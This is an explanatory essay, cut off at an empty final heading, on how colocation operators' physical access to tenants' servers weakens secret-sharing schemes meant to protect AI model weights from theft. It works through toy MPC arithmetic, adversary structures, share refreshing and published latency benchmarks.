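# Colocation operators and remote-hands staff with physical access to many tenants' servers

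## How colocation works and how model weights can be split among hosts

In colocation, a data center operator rents space to companies that bring their own servers. The operator provides the building, electricity, cooling and network cabling, and its staff control entry. The companies, called tenants, own the servers and decide what runs on them. Operators typically also sell a service called remote hands, in which their technicians do physical work on the servers of tenants whose engineers are far away, from pressing a power button to swapping a part.

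Suppose an AI company wants to protect its model from theft. It splits the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, into three shares, so that any one or two of them reveal nothing about the weights. It gives each share to a different host, and the hosts are separate companies with their own owners, engineers and passwords. A thief would have to get into all three hosts, but they all rent space in the same building from the same operator, whose night shift answers their repair tickets. How far do cages, audits and escort rules limit what that operator could reach?

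### Who controls what in a shared building

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) sorts data centers by owner and purpose. An enterprise data center belongs to the company whose machines fill it. In a colocation center, a third party owns the building and rents space to other organisations. A cloud data center belongs to a company that lets customers use its computers remotely, so customers never own or visit the machines. The categories overlap because cloud companies are big tenants of colocation operators. Shah and Feldman (2026) write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and roughly a fifth of global computing capacity.

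A colocation operator's staff have physical access to tenants' servers, but the operator has no login on them. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, describe operators as responsible only for power and networking, with tenants in full control of their own software. A cloud company, by contrast, runs the hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' programs apart on a shared machine, and so can access those programs without touching the hardware.

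How often they have reason to do so depends on the lease. In retail colocation, a tenant rents a cabinet or a cage in a hall full of other companies' machines. A cage has steel mesh walls and a locking door. Equinix, one of the largest operators, says in its annual report for 2025 that a tenant too small for a cage can rent a locked cabinet, typically inside a cage that several tenants share. In wholesale colocation, a tenant rents at least an enclosed suite of its own, and sometimes a whole floor or building.

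Equinix's *Hyperscale vs. Colocation* (2020) compares retail colocation to staying in a hotel, and wholesale colocation to leasing property and building your own hotel on it. Retail contracts typically last one to three years, and wholesale leases five to twenty. Wholesale tenants usually have to supply the staff who run and maintain the space. *Retail vs wholesale* (Rogers, 2025) also describes deals in which the operator provides little more than an outer shell with power and network access, and the tenant fits out the interior. So the operator's technicians routinely work among the machines in a retail hall, but probably do so far less in a wholesale suite, even where the operator still runs the building around it.

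Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google among them), are natural wholesale tenants. They also use retail facilities, because a hyperscaler typically does not let other companies connect inside its own data centers and instead puts a network node in a colocation facility nearby. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack, that mainly rent out AI chips. Equinix counts more than 10,500 customers and 280 data centers, and includes neoclouds and AI model providers in the "ecosystem" it advertises to customers, but this does not show which of them share a building. Shah and Feldman remark that landlords rarely advertise who else is on the floor, so three hosts could plausibly end up in the same building without anyone planning or noticing it.

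Tenants in the same building can connect their machines directly by cable. The operator installs this cable, called a cross-connect, often through a meet-me room, which the operator controls and where the lines of tenants and telecom carriers join. CoreSite, another operator, sells this cabling work alongside equipment installation. A cross-connect is an obvious choice for the hosts of a split model because they have to exchange data constantly. The operator has access to the cable along its whole length, though the hosts can encrypt what they send over it.

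### One dead server in Singapore

A tenant that wants something fixed files a ticket. Equinix's *Submit a Smart Hands Order* sets out the steps for its remote-hands service. The tenant picks a job from a catalogue, names the data center, cage and cabinet, attaches instructions and chooses a time. It can also ask the technician to phone before starting or to exchange messages during the work. Digital Realty, a rival operator, uses a similar form, with a field for the cage and a category for "Equipment troubleshoot or replacement". In *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2023*, Langer and Aslam count five barriers between the street and a tenant's equipment at Equinix sites, the last of which is the gate of the cage or cabinet. They explain that a remote-hands request automatically authorises Equinix's own technicians to go through.

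The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, keeps many of its repair tickets public. One of them, Wikimedia Phabricator's *cp5022 is unreachable* (2026), follows a server at an Equinix facility in Singapore. The server stopped responding on 13 January 2026, both on its main network port and on the separate management port that engineers use when the main system is down. A Wikimedia engineer, working on US Pacific time, wrote an order giving Equinix's technicians the server's rack, its position in the rack and its serial number. He asked them to trace the two power cables, unplug both for 30 seconds, plug them back in and check that the machine started. They did, but the server still didn't respond. He then asked them to attach a crash cart, a trolley with a screen and keyboard, but that did not help either.

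Wikimedia next sent a local contractor, who plugged in his own display and saw an error message that a 5-volt supply on the main board was out of range. In March an engineer sent by Dell, the manufacturer, replaced the power distribution board, but this didn't fix the problem. In April an engineer replaced the main board but damaged a processor socket while doing so. A working board was installed on a later visit, but one of the two processors then turned out to be dead.

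This was an ordinary repair, and the server held no AI model. But one fault brought the operator's technicians, an outside contractor and a manufacturer's repair crew to the same machine, while its owner followed by chat and photograph from another continent. A dead server is a poor target because its working memory empties when the power goes, but the other servers in the rack are still running. The Wikimedia engineer postponed one visit partly because anyone working in an open rack can bump a cable.

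Remote hands also work inside the server case. Wikimedia Phabricator's *hw troubleshooting* (2026) records that when a memory module failed in a different Wikimedia server in July 2026, colleagues shipped three replacements to the site and planned to have remote hands fit one. The catalogue in Equinix's *Order Types* includes replacing equipment, moving cables, rotating backup tapes and giving the tenant a live connection to its own device through an Equinix-owned laptop. Under Equinix's *Other operational changes* (2026), staff do not ask permission before entering a cage for service work or routine maintenance unless the tenant has registered a restriction.

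### Splitting a weight

The weights are the part of a model worth stealing, because most of the rest is already public. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, a 2026 paper on hiding users' prompts from cloud providers, describes the structure of a modern language model's operations as largely standard and often published, and identifies the learned numbers, or weights, as the provider's core property. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on any sufficient set of chips. The owner cannot revoke the copy, measure its use or stop the new holder from retraining it to remove its refusals.

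Encrypting the weights on disk protects them only while the model isn't loaded. To answer a question, an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights into memory, where they stay as long as the service runs. With secret sharing, the hosts instead compute on pieces of the weights and never assemble the full set.

As a toy example, suppose a model has a single weight, 17, which its owner splits into three shares. All arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 counts, so every share is a number from 0 to 100. The owner draws the first two shares at random from that range, say 60 and 45, and subtracts both from 17 to get the third. The result is −88, and adding 101 brings it into range as 13. The three shares sum to 118, which is 17 modulo 101.

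Now let a thief get hold of 60 and 45. They sum to 105, or 4, so for any weight *w* the missing share would have to be *w* − 4:

| If the weight were | the missing share would be |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97 |
| 17 | 13 |
| 50 | 46 |
| 100 | 96 |

For every weight from 0 to 100, exactly one value of the missing share fits. The owner could have split any given weight in 101 × 101 = 10,201 equally likely ways, and exactly one of those starts with 60 and 45. The pair was therefore equally likely whatever the weight was, so the thief learns nothing about the weight from seeing it. The same is true of the other pairs, since 45 and 13 leave a missing share of *w* − 58, and 60 and 13 leave *w* − 73. More computing power doesn't help a thief who has only two shares, but one who has all three can find the weight by addition.

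Real weights are fractions, so working systems scale and round them to whole numbers and use a far larger modulus. Liu and colleagues ran their secret-sharing test on 64-bit integers. Each weight is split into fresh random shares, so each host holds one random-looking number per weight.

To run a model, the hosts must be able to calculate with their shares. Multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together without showing one another their secret inputs. Some steps require no communication between the hosts. To multiply the weight by a public number, say 3, each host multiplies its own share by 3. Modulo 101, the shares 60, 45 and 13 become 79, 34 and 39. These sum to 152, which is 51 modulo 101, and 51 is 17 × 3.

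The parties do have to communicate to multiply two secret numbers, such as a weight *x* and a user's input *y*. *SecureRouter* (2026) uses a standard method for two parties that also works for three. The parties receive shares of two random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product *c* in advance. They then reveal only the differences *ε* = *x* − *a* and *δ* = *y* − *b*, which look random because *a* and *b* are random. Since *xy* = *c* + *εb* + *δa* + *εδ*, each party can then compute its share of the product on its own.

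With *x* = 17, *y* = 3, *a* = 40 and *b* = 90, *c* is 65 modulo 101, and the differences everyone sees are 78 and 14. The four terms come to 65 + 51 + 55 + 82 = 253, which is 51 modulo 101, the same as 17 × 3. Nobody has seen 17 or 3, but the multiplication required a round of messages. A language model needs an enormous number of multiplications, many of which must wait for the results of earlier ones. The resulting delay is a reason to connect the hosts with short cables and put them in the same building.

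### When two shares are enough

The scheme above requires all three shares to recover the weight, but others require fewer. For example, the first host could hold 60 and 45, the second 45 and 13, and the third 13 and 60. One host alone still can't infer anything about the weight, by the argument just given, but any two hosts together hold all three numbers and can recover it.

Shamir's secret sharing gets the same result with one number per host. The owner picks a random slope, say 30, and uses the line 17 + 30*s* modulo 101, whose height at *s* = 0 is the weight, 17. The three hosts get the heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 47, 77 and 6. Any two points determine the line, so any two hosts can recover the weight together. The first two, for example, can compute 2 × 47 − 77 = 17. One host alone can't work out the weight, because every possible weight has a line that passes through that host's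 point.

An owner might want this because the secret survives if one host loses its data, but a thief needs to break into only two hosts instead of the three required in the earlier scheme. Cryptographers call the largest number of shares that together reveal nothing the privacy threshold, *t*. It is 2 in the first scheme and 1 in the other two. All three schemes can be described as "split among three companies," so readers can't tell much about how safe the weights are without knowing *t*.

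### Does anyone serve a frontier model this way?

As of December 2026, no company is known to serve a frontier model from secret-shared weights. A company could be doing it without saying so, but the slow speeds make that hard to believe. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on cryptographic inference, and most of the tests it covers use models no larger than BERT, a small language model from 2018. A model with 7 billion weights, which is also small by current standards, takes about five minutes to produce a single token (a word or a piece of one).

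Liu and colleagues call the adoption of such demanding MPC applications "limited and isolated", and their early examples, Meta's Private Lift and Google's Private Join and Compute, are tools for analysing combined data. Much of the work on language models aims instead to keep a user's prompt from the company that runs the model. *FuseFSS* (2026), for example, speeds up inference across two servers, and its stated aim is to keep prompts and the intermediate values computed from them confidential, in settings such as healthcare and finance that it "can support". The three hosts with one landlord are therefore hypothetical, but anyone who did split a model among tenants would have to deal with the same landlords, leases and repair tickets that existing tenants do.

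### What the non-collusion assumption takes for granted

Every guarantee above depends on the non-collusion assumption, which is that no one obtains more than *t* shares. Despite the name, this assumption can fail without hosts conspiring with each other. A hacker who breaks into enough hosts can also defeat the scheme, and so can an employee of a fourth company who has keys to enough of the hosts' cages.

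The usual defence of the assumption is about incentives. Liu and colleagues argue that large computing providers have good economic reasons not to collude, since the damage to their reputation from any evidence of misbehaviour would outweigh the value of the stolen data. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* makes a similar argument for trusting cloud providers. This seems reasonable for a company making a deliberate choice, but it is weaker for a technician on a night shift, who has much less reputation to lose and may never be connected with the theft. The argument also depends on the value of what could be stolen. Liu and colleagues have in mind organisations such as banks and hospitals pooling their records, but the weights of a frontier model might be worth much more to the right buyer.

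They reject the idea that two parties in one cloud data center provide real distributed trust, because a malicious employee of the cloud company could inspect both parties' memory. They are more hopeful about colocation, where tenants control their own software, but call the operator's physical access to both parties' machines a major drawback, because a malicious operator could install hardware inside the servers to eavesdrop on the memory. They suggest either a tamper-proof cage that destroys the data when someone breaches it, which they leave to future work, or a guard employed by the tenant.

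It helps to take the assumption apart, because "no one obtains more than *t* shares" can be true for quite different reasons.

One is that nobody can physically get to enough of the hosts. An operator's reach is the set of hosts whose running servers or cables its staff can get to, whether or not anyone misuses that access. Reach depends on leases, floor plans and badges, and cages and escort rules are meant to reduce it.

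Another is lack of ability, because someone with physical access to a server still has to get the share out of it. A drive pulled from the rack can't be read if the host encrypted it and kept the key elsewhere, and cutting the power clears the memory. Reading the memory of a running machine takes equipment and skill. It takes more of both if the host uses confidential computing, a set of processor features that encrypt a program's memory and let outsiders verify what code is running.

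Lack of will is another barrier. A person may have the access and the skill but not want to misuse them, which is surely the normal case. Hiring checks, fear of prosecution and ordinary decency provide this protection, but a bribe or a threat can undo it. The argument from reputation also applies only to will, not to access or ability.

The skill, motive and physical access needed for a theft need not belong to the same person. A foreign intelligence service may be able to build a device that reads memory, and want to use it, but lack someone who can reach the rack. Shah and Feldman describe how a technician with regular access could swap an ordinary component for one altered to send data elsewhere, though they cite no case of anyone stealing a model this way. If each of the three hosts were housed by a different colocation operator, the service would probably have to recruit or fool someone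 at each one. If one operator housed all three, a single technician might be enough.

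## How one shared operator weakens a secret-sharing guarantee

Whether a single technician is enough to break the guarantee depends on which hosts the technician's employer houses and on the privacy threshold *t*. An operator's reach is the set of hosts that run a server holding their share at one of the operator's sites. It can be found by listing the operators that each host uses for those servers, then regrouping the list by operator. The guarantee is exposed if any operator's reach includes more than *t* hosts.

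Say hosts A and B rent from operator X, and host C rents from operator Y. If any two hosts can recover the weights (*t* = 1), X's staff can get everything a thief needs. If recovery takes all three (*t* = 2), X's staff also need C, so a hacker with an accomplice at X has to break into only C instead of all three companies. In general, a thief with an accomplice at an operator with access to *r* hosts' servers needs *t* + 1 − *r* further break-ins.

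"Exposed" refers only to access, and the staff would still need the skill and the will to take the shares.

### Which hosts can fall together

The privacy threshold is only a number of hosts, so it is the same for every pair. In the example above, however, one operator can reach both A and B, while no single operator can reach both B and C.

In 1997 Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer replaced the count of players with a list of groups, called an adversary structure. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer define it in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation* as the set of all groups of players that can cheat together without breaking the security of the computation. If a group is on the list, so is every smaller group inside it. A threshold is the special case that lists every group of up to *t* players. To protect against any single operator, the owner lists the group of servers that each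 operator can physically access.

Hirt and Maurer also proved that if the corrupted players only read data and don't tamper with it, the players can compute any function securely exactly when no two groups on the list together include every player. This security holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. In this model, the attacker can permanently see all of a corrupted player's variables, which is roughly what a thief would get from a probe left in a running server.

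The three hosts fail this test because X's group (A and B) and Y's group (C) together include all of them. They could still compute on the shares, but only with cryptography that a powerful enough computer could break, or with random numbers that an outside party supplies.

A fourth host, D, renting from a third operator, W, changes the answer. The owner can split the weight 17 into 60, 45 and 13 as before, and give each number to every host outside one operator's reach:

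| Number | Hosts that hold it | Operator that cannot reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | C and D | X |
| 45 | A, B and D | Y |
| 13 | A, B and C | W |

Each operator is now missing one number, and no two operators' groups cover all four hosts. An ordinary threshold can't match this. Setting *t* = 1 doesn't account for X's access to two hosts, and *t* = 2 fails Hirt and Maurer's test because two pairs of hosts can cover all four. The arrangement protects only against reading, but a thief only needs to read the weights to steal them.

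A and B hold the same two numbers, so B is a useful backup for A but adds nothing to secrecy. For secrecy, two hosts with the same colocation operator count as one. Malkhi and Reiter reached a similar view in *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, which studies how to keep copies of data consistent when some servers are faulty or captured. They criticise simple thresholds because servers that are close together, or under the same administration, may be captured together. One of their constructions treats each cluster of servers as a single "super-element".

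Hirt and Tschudi, in *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation*, say that protocols built on these finer lists are typically orders of magnitude less efficient than threshold protocols, because the list can grow exponentially. They expect about a million groups for 25 players. But a list based on operators' reach needs at most one full-sized group per operator, so the overhead should be manageable for a handful of hosts. Hirt and Tschudi also think that lists describe real situations better than thresholds do when there are few players.

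### The odds of sharing a landlord by chance

Suppose the owner picks three companies without asking where they rent, and each host chooses one operator independently. An operator with a fraction *s* of the market gets each host with probability *s*. It gets exactly two of the three with probability 3*s*²(1 − *s*) and all three with probability *s*³, so it gets at least two with probability 3*s*² − 2*s*³.

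Two operators can't both house at least two of three hosts, so the probabilities for different operators simply add up. The chance that at least two hosts share an operator is therefore 3Σ*s*² − 2Σ*s*³, and the chance that all three do is Σ*s*³. For a market with four operators:

| Operator's part of the market | Houses at least two hosts | Houses all three |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 6.4% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
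| 20% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Any of the four | 70% | 10% |

A single operator can reconstruct the secret 70 percent of the time if any two of the three hosts are enough, and 10 percent of the time if all three are needed. The largest operator accounts for half of the 70 percent. With ten operators of equal size, the figures fall to 28 percent and 1 percent.

Adding hosts gives only limited protection. With five hosts, any three of which can recover the weights, the chance that one operator has physical access to three or more is still about 55 percent in the four-operator market and about 9 percent with ten operators of equal size.

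These numbers are illustrative, because the market fractions are invented and real hosts don't choose independently. Hosts that exchange data constantly have a reason to place their servers close together, which raises the odds that at least two of them share an operator. A shortage of suitable buildings also raises the odds. If only two operators in a city have enough power and cooling for AI servers, at least two of any three hosts in that city must share one. The calculation assumes that the owner checks only how many companies are hosting. An owner who also requires each host to use a different operator can reduce the odds to zero, provided the hosts comply and the owner can check.

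### Backup sites

A host may run the same service at two sites so that a fire or power cut at one doesn't take it offline. If both sites hold a copy of the host's share, two operators can reach that share.

Suppose each of the three hosts uses two of ten equal operators, picked at random, instead of one. The probability that a given operator houses a given host then rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The probability that it houses at least two of the three rises from 0.028 to 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, and the expected number of operators that do so rises from 0.28 to 1.04.

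That figure is an average rather than a probability, because several operators can now reach two hosts at once. The chance that at least one operator can do so is about 79 percent, up from 28 percent. The expected number of operators that can reach all three hosts also rises, from 0.01 to 0.08.

A second site can reduce exposure if it holds a piece of the share rather than a copy. A host whose share is 60 could keep 25 at one site and 35 at the other, so an operator would have to reach both sites to get the share. Hirt and Maurer's protocols rest on the same idea, which Fitzi and colleagues explain as a group of machines jointly doing everything that one player would have done. But the host then goes down whenever either site does, so the second site no longer works as a backup. Splitting the share also adds messages to a computation that is already slow.

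### Refreshing the shares

A thief could copy A's share in March and B's in September, then combine them. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposes a defence in which the hosts regularly replace their shares with new ones for the same secret and erase the old ones.

In the earlier example, the weight 17 lies on the line 17 + 30*s* modulo 101, and the hosts at positions 1, 2 and 3 hold 47, 77 and 6. To refresh these shares, each host picks a random line that passes through zero at *s* = 0 and sends every other host its line's value at that host's position. If the slopes are 5, 40 and 76, they sum to 20 modulo 101, so the hosts add 20, 40 and 60 to their shares, which become 67, 16 and 66.

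The new shares lie on the line 17 + 50*s*, so the weight is still 17, and the first two hosts can recover it as 2 × 67 − 16 = 118, which is 17 modulo 101. A thief with the first host's old share and the second host's new one gets 2 × 47 − 16 = 78. Because the added slope was random, any other result was just as likely, so the thief learns nothing from it.

This is practical even for a big model. For a trillion weights stored as 64-bit integers, each host would send 8 terabytes to each of the others. A 200-gigabit-per-second link, which Liu and colleagues used in their tests, carries that in under six minutes at full rate.

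Refreshing the shares gives an attacker less time to break into enough servers. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years, where weekly refreshes leave the attacker one week instead of five years. They assume that the attacker controls no more than the permitted number of servers in any period. A server attacked during a refresh counts towards both the period before and the period after. They also assume that the system's managers can remove an attacker they detect, for instance by rebooting the server.

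A shared operator undermines both of these assumptions. X's staff can reach both A and B in any given week. Rebooting a server may remove malware, but it doesn't revoke the staff's physical access. If a technician had left working memory-reading devices in both servers, they would capture the new shares as soon as the servers computed them.

Frequent refreshes still protect against a technician with occasional access, but not against one whose access continues. Someone who opens A's server for one repair ticket and B's for another eight months later, leaving no device behind, would get two shares that can't be combined.

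### Disk, memory and cable

Encryption protects a share on disk as long as the key stays out of reach. If the key is stored in the same machine, taking the whole machine may be enough to read the share. If the server fetches its key over the network when it starts, the host has to decide when to release the key. A server that restarts after an unexplained power cut looks much like one that somebody has tampered with.

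An eavesdropper may learn little from the messages between hosts, even if they are unencrypted. In the multiplication in the previous section, the hosts announced the weight minus a random number *a*. That difference was 78, and someone tapping the cross-connect would learn nothing about the weight from it. But the hosts had received their shares of *a* in advance. A thief who had also tapped that delivery would know that *a* was 40 and could recover the weight by adding 78 and 40, which gives 118, or 17 modulo 101.

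Deliveries of shares and random numbers, and the messages that refresh shares, therefore need encryption. Even then, someone with access to the cable can see when the hosts exchange data and how much. This may reveal the model's rough size and how busy it is, but probably little about the weights, since the hosts go through the same steps whatever values they compute on.

If a separate company supplies the random numbers, it knows *a*, and every host sees the difference between the weight and *a*. An operator that houses both the supplier and a single host can therefore access enough information to recover the weight, even in a scheme where *t* = 2. The supplier belongs on the list with the hosts, unless the model's owner generates the random numbers itself.

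Memory is harder to protect than the disk or the network connection, because a host needs its share in usable form to compute with it. The disk and network keys normally sit in memory too while the server is running, so an attacker who can read memory can use them to decrypt both. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory, and the processor decrypts it only as it enters the chip's own caches. Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) note in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* that such features generally don't hide which memory addresses a program uses. That matters less here, for the same reason that message timing matters less. Laboratory attacks test how well the encryption resists someone with tools and access to the server.

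### Is a shared landlord a form of collusion?

Papers on secret sharing often defend the non-collusion assumption by citing who runs the servers. *Pura* (2025), which proposes a private face-recognition system with two servers, places them with different or even competing cloud providers and calls collusion between the providers "unrealistic". *MORSE* (2024) argues that a provider that revealed its shares to a competitor would be giving it evidence of a data leak, which the competitor could use to take action under privacy law and win over the provider's customers.

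The case that a shared operator defeats this defence goes as follows:

1. The weights stay secret only if nobody obtains more than *t* shares.
2. The reason to expect this is that the hosts are rivals and would punish one another for leaks.
3. Rivalry between hosts doesn't restrain an operator's staff who take shares without the hosts' knowledge.
4. One operator's staff can get to more than *t* hosts.
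5. Someone who can get to a running server can take its share.
6. So the secrecy of the weights depends on one operator's staff choosing not to take them.

The opening premise is just the definition of the guarantee. The claim about rivalry fairly describes *Pura* and *MORSE*, but other papers defend the no-collusion assumption more broadly. *P²RAG* (2026), which describes a private document-search service, takes its reasons from *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation* (Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova, 2011): collusion may be infeasible or too costly, or physical barriers, the law or conflicting interests may prevent it.

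Rivalry between the hosts doesn't seem to restrain the operator's staff. The deterrent in *MORSE* works because a host that leaks its shares gives its rival evidence, but a technician who copies shares from both hosts gives neither any evidence. *Silent Guardians* (2026), a paper on evaluating decision trees over private data, suggests game-theoretic schemes that make collusion a losing choice for the servers, but a penalty on the hosts wouldn't deter someone who doesn't work for them.

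The argument rests on two premises that don't follow from the mathematics: that one operator's staff can reach enough hosts to meet the threshold, and that they could then take the shares. The first depends on leases and cages, and the second on the hardware.

The obvious objection is that access to several shares is not collusion. The guarantee assumes that nobody obtains too many shares, not that nobody could. An operator with thousands of customers has a reputation to protect, and its staff can go to prison for stealing from them. If they leave the shares alone, three shares in one building are as secret as three on different continents. All hosts also have some dependencies in common, and Liu and colleagues accept some "ambient trust" in chip makers and supply chains wherever the servers are. If the ability to cheat counted as collusion, hardly any real system would meet the assumption.

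I think this reply is right about the word but misses much of the problem. Kamara and colleagues also argue that collusion might not happen because separate attackers may lack the capacity or opportunity to compromise the same system. A shared operator provides that opportunity. Dauterman and colleagues state the guarantee in terms of *independent* corruptions, and break-ins at A and B aren't independent if the same keys open both cages.

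They treat other shared suppliers the same way. Blockdaemon runs servers for many members of blockchain networks, and they count this as a weakness because a break-in at the company could compromise a large part of a network. They don't accuse Blockdaemon of anything. According to *P²RAG*, the messaging service Signal uses secure hardware from different makers in its key-recovery system so that it doesn't have to trust just one.

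An operator's honesty is a good reason to expect the weights to stay secret, but relying on it means depending on one company, which the owner split the weights to avoid. Liu and colleagues make this point about clouds, arguing that if everyone already trusts a single provider, it could run the whole computation without the slow cryptography. A colocation operator is a milder case, since its staff would have to attack each host's hardware to get that host's share.

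## Speed tests and live systems: why share holders may sit close together

The simplest way to prevent one operator's staff from having access to several hosts would be to put the hosts in different countries. That would also slow the model, because the hosts exchange data throughout every calculation. The size of the slowdown depends on the cryptography and the job, and moving the hosts closer together removes much of it well before they are in the same building.

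### What distance costs

Liu and colleagues distinguish two families of MPC that use the network differently. In protocols based on secret sharing, the delay comes from the messages that each multiplication needs. Independent multiplications can share a message, so the delay grows with the number of layers, which is the length of the longest chain of multiplications where each needs the result of the one before. Each layer takes a full round trip between the hosts.

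Garbled circuits, usually a two-party method, have the opposite problem, which is the amount of data they send. One party writes the calculation as a circuit of logic gates and sends the other an encrypted version to evaluate. The data flows in one direction and the receiver can work on it as it arrives, so there is little waiting. But every AND gate adds 32 bytes to the transfer. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers by the schoolbook method needs roughly 1,000 AND gates, or 32 kilobytes, so a million multiplications need about 32 gigabytes. Sending that at 100 megabits per second takes around 43 minutes.

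Operators can buy more bandwidth between hosts, although cloud companies charge for data that leaves their networks and long-distance capacity is expensive. Delay is harder to reduce because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A round trip between two hosts 100 kilometres apart therefore takes at least a millisecond, however much the operators spend.

*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) estimates how long two parties need to run BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, on a 128-token input. With a standard secret-sharing protocol, this takes 5.2 seconds when a round trip takes 0.02 milliseconds, and 182 seconds when it takes 70 milliseconds. The bandwidth is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from delay. Dividing the extra time by the extra delay per round trip gives about 2,500 sequential round trips.

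These figures are partly calculated, because Huang and colleagues ran both parties on one machine and worked out the network time from the number of rounds and the size of the messages.

They also tested function secret sharing, in which the parties receive large one-time keys beforehand and then need fewer exchanges. That cuts the long-distance time to 33 seconds and the local time to 1.3 seconds. If the parties have to make and deliver the keys while the user waits, the times rise to 38 and 5.9 seconds.

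Distance slows processing much less when there are many inputs to process at once, because they can share the same round trips. In batches of 128, the standard protocol handles 0.49 inputs per second over the fast local network and 0.29 over the long-distance one. So a company sorting an archive overnight could probably keep its hosts far apart. This would work less well for a chatbot, because a batch takes over seven minutes at the long-distance rate, and a model that writes text has to go through all its layers again for every token.

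### Stockholm to Stockholm, Stockholm to Seoul

Most tests of this kind simulate the network, but *Federated Inference* (2026) is more useful here because it reports runs between real Amazon data centres. Three parties held secret shares of an image-recognition model, so no single party had its weights. The models were LeNet, which is tiny, and ResNet-18, which is larger but still far smaller than a modern language model.

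| Location of the three servers | Round trip | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One zone in Stockholm | 0.2 ms | 0.31 s | 6.2 s |
| Different zones in Stockholm | 1.2 ms | 0.59 s | 7.1 s |
| London, Paris and Stockholm | 6–32 ms | 9.1 s | 44 s |
| Seoul and Stockholm | 250 ms | 73 s | 310 s |
| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 170–295 ms | 84 s | 366 s |

The LeNet column follows the round-trip rule closely. Moving from one Stockholm zone to several added about 0.96 milliseconds to each round trip and 0.28 seconds to the run, which implies roughly 290 round trips. At 250 milliseconds each, 290 round trips take 73 seconds, the same time as the Seoul test.

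Amazon's zones are separate groups of data centres within a region. Splitting the parties between zones made ResNet-18 only 15 percent slower, while splitting them between continents made it 50 times slower. For this model at least, speed is a reason to keep the parties in one metropolitan area, but it gives them little reason to share a building. However, the test servers were small and slow, with two virtual processors each, and faster machines would spend a larger part of their time waiting for the network.

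### Language models with hidden weights

*Comet* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, with both the weights and the user's prompt split into shares. The system predicts which parts of the model will output zero and skips computing them. With a 512-token prompt, it took 7.0 minutes to produce one token over a 5 gigabit-per-second connection and 194.8 minutes at 100 megabits per second. Puma, an older system, took 14.9 and 722.7 minutes respectively.

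Yan and colleagues label the two speeds as local and wide-area networks, but the results seem to depend much more on bandwidth than on distance. For a 16-token reply, the servers exchanged 659 gigabytes. Sending that much at 5 gigabits per second takes 1,054 seconds, and the reported communication time was 1,051 seconds, so network delay can't have contributed much. Hosts on different continents with a fast enough line could avoid most of the three hours, though they would have to pay for it. At 2 cents per gigabyte, the transfer price Huang and colleagues use for Amazon's dedicated links, the 16-token reply would cost about $13 in data charges alone.

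Other tests are weaker evidence of speed over real distances. In *MPCache*, Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut the time per token by up to half by discarding stored context that matters little to the answer, but they measured this in a local-network setting. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports local and wide-area results for up to 63 parties, but all the parties ran on 11 servers rented from Alibaba Cloud, with software imitating both networks. *FuseFSS* treats the model's weights as public by default, so its speeds don't show how much hiding them would slow it down.

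The way researchers test these systems doesn't match the way they expect people to use them. Yan and colleagues say that operators usually place the servers in different clouds to meet the non-collusion requirement, yet their system is practical only at the speed they call local, and that speed, seven minutes a token, may itself be too slow. Huang and colleagues argue that non-collusion is hard to guarantee when all the servers are in one place, so they treat the wide-area figures as the main result and the local ones as an optimistic reference point.

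### Two servers and a cable

Liu and colleagues conclude the opposite, that MPC should move onto fast local networks and that someone should find a safe way to do it. Their experiment used two servers joined by a cable, with no switch between them. One server supplied a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and the other a list of 1,024 numbers, and together they multiplied the two without revealing either.

The baseline used a 10-gigabit network card and the ordinary Linux networking software. The second setup used a 200-gigabit card and partly rewritten versions of two widely used MPC programs, EMP-Toolkit for garbled circuits and MP-SPDZ for secret sharing.

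The faster card alone made little difference to EMP-Toolkit, because the program couldn't use all the bandwidth it already had. Most of the gain came from cutting the processor's workload. Remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card move data between two machines' memories without involving the operating system, freed processor time for the cryptography. More efficient code for the logic gates and for encryption brought the total speedup to about 4.5 times. The researchers then removed the network from the program, which gives wrong answers but shows where the time goes, and the program ran no faster.

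The same RDMA code made MP-SPDZ about four times slower. The code was designed to move large volumes of data, but MP-SPDZ sends many small messages and waits for each reply. The researchers rewrote the code to send every message immediately and stopped the program from switching between threads, because switching now took longer than waiting for the network. The final version was about 10 times faster than the original.

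Both figures compare one local setup with another, because the team didn't test a long-distance link. Their larger estimate, of up to three orders of magnitude from moving off a wide-area network, multiplies three factors of about ten:

| Source of the speedup | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a wide-area network with a local one | up to nearly 10 | Measured in earlier work by others |
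| Redesigning the software for fast local networks | 4.5 or 10 | Measured by Liu and colleagues |
| Using many processor cores and more network cards | about 10 | Projected |

The projection has some support, because a single core used only about 30 of the 200 available gigabits per second for garbled circuits and 5 for secret sharing, which left bandwidth for more cores. But it assumes that the work divides neatly between cores. It also takes close to the best case for each factor, and Liu and colleagues themselves call it optimistic.

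The speed test multiplied a matrix by a list of numbers and didn't run a whole language model. Such multiplications are most of what a language model does, and a model with 7 billion weights needs nearly 7,000 of the tested size for each token. It also needs other operations in between, such as the softmax function that turns scores into proportions, and these take many extra rounds. So the tenfold gain may not carry over to a whole model.

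### How close is close enough?

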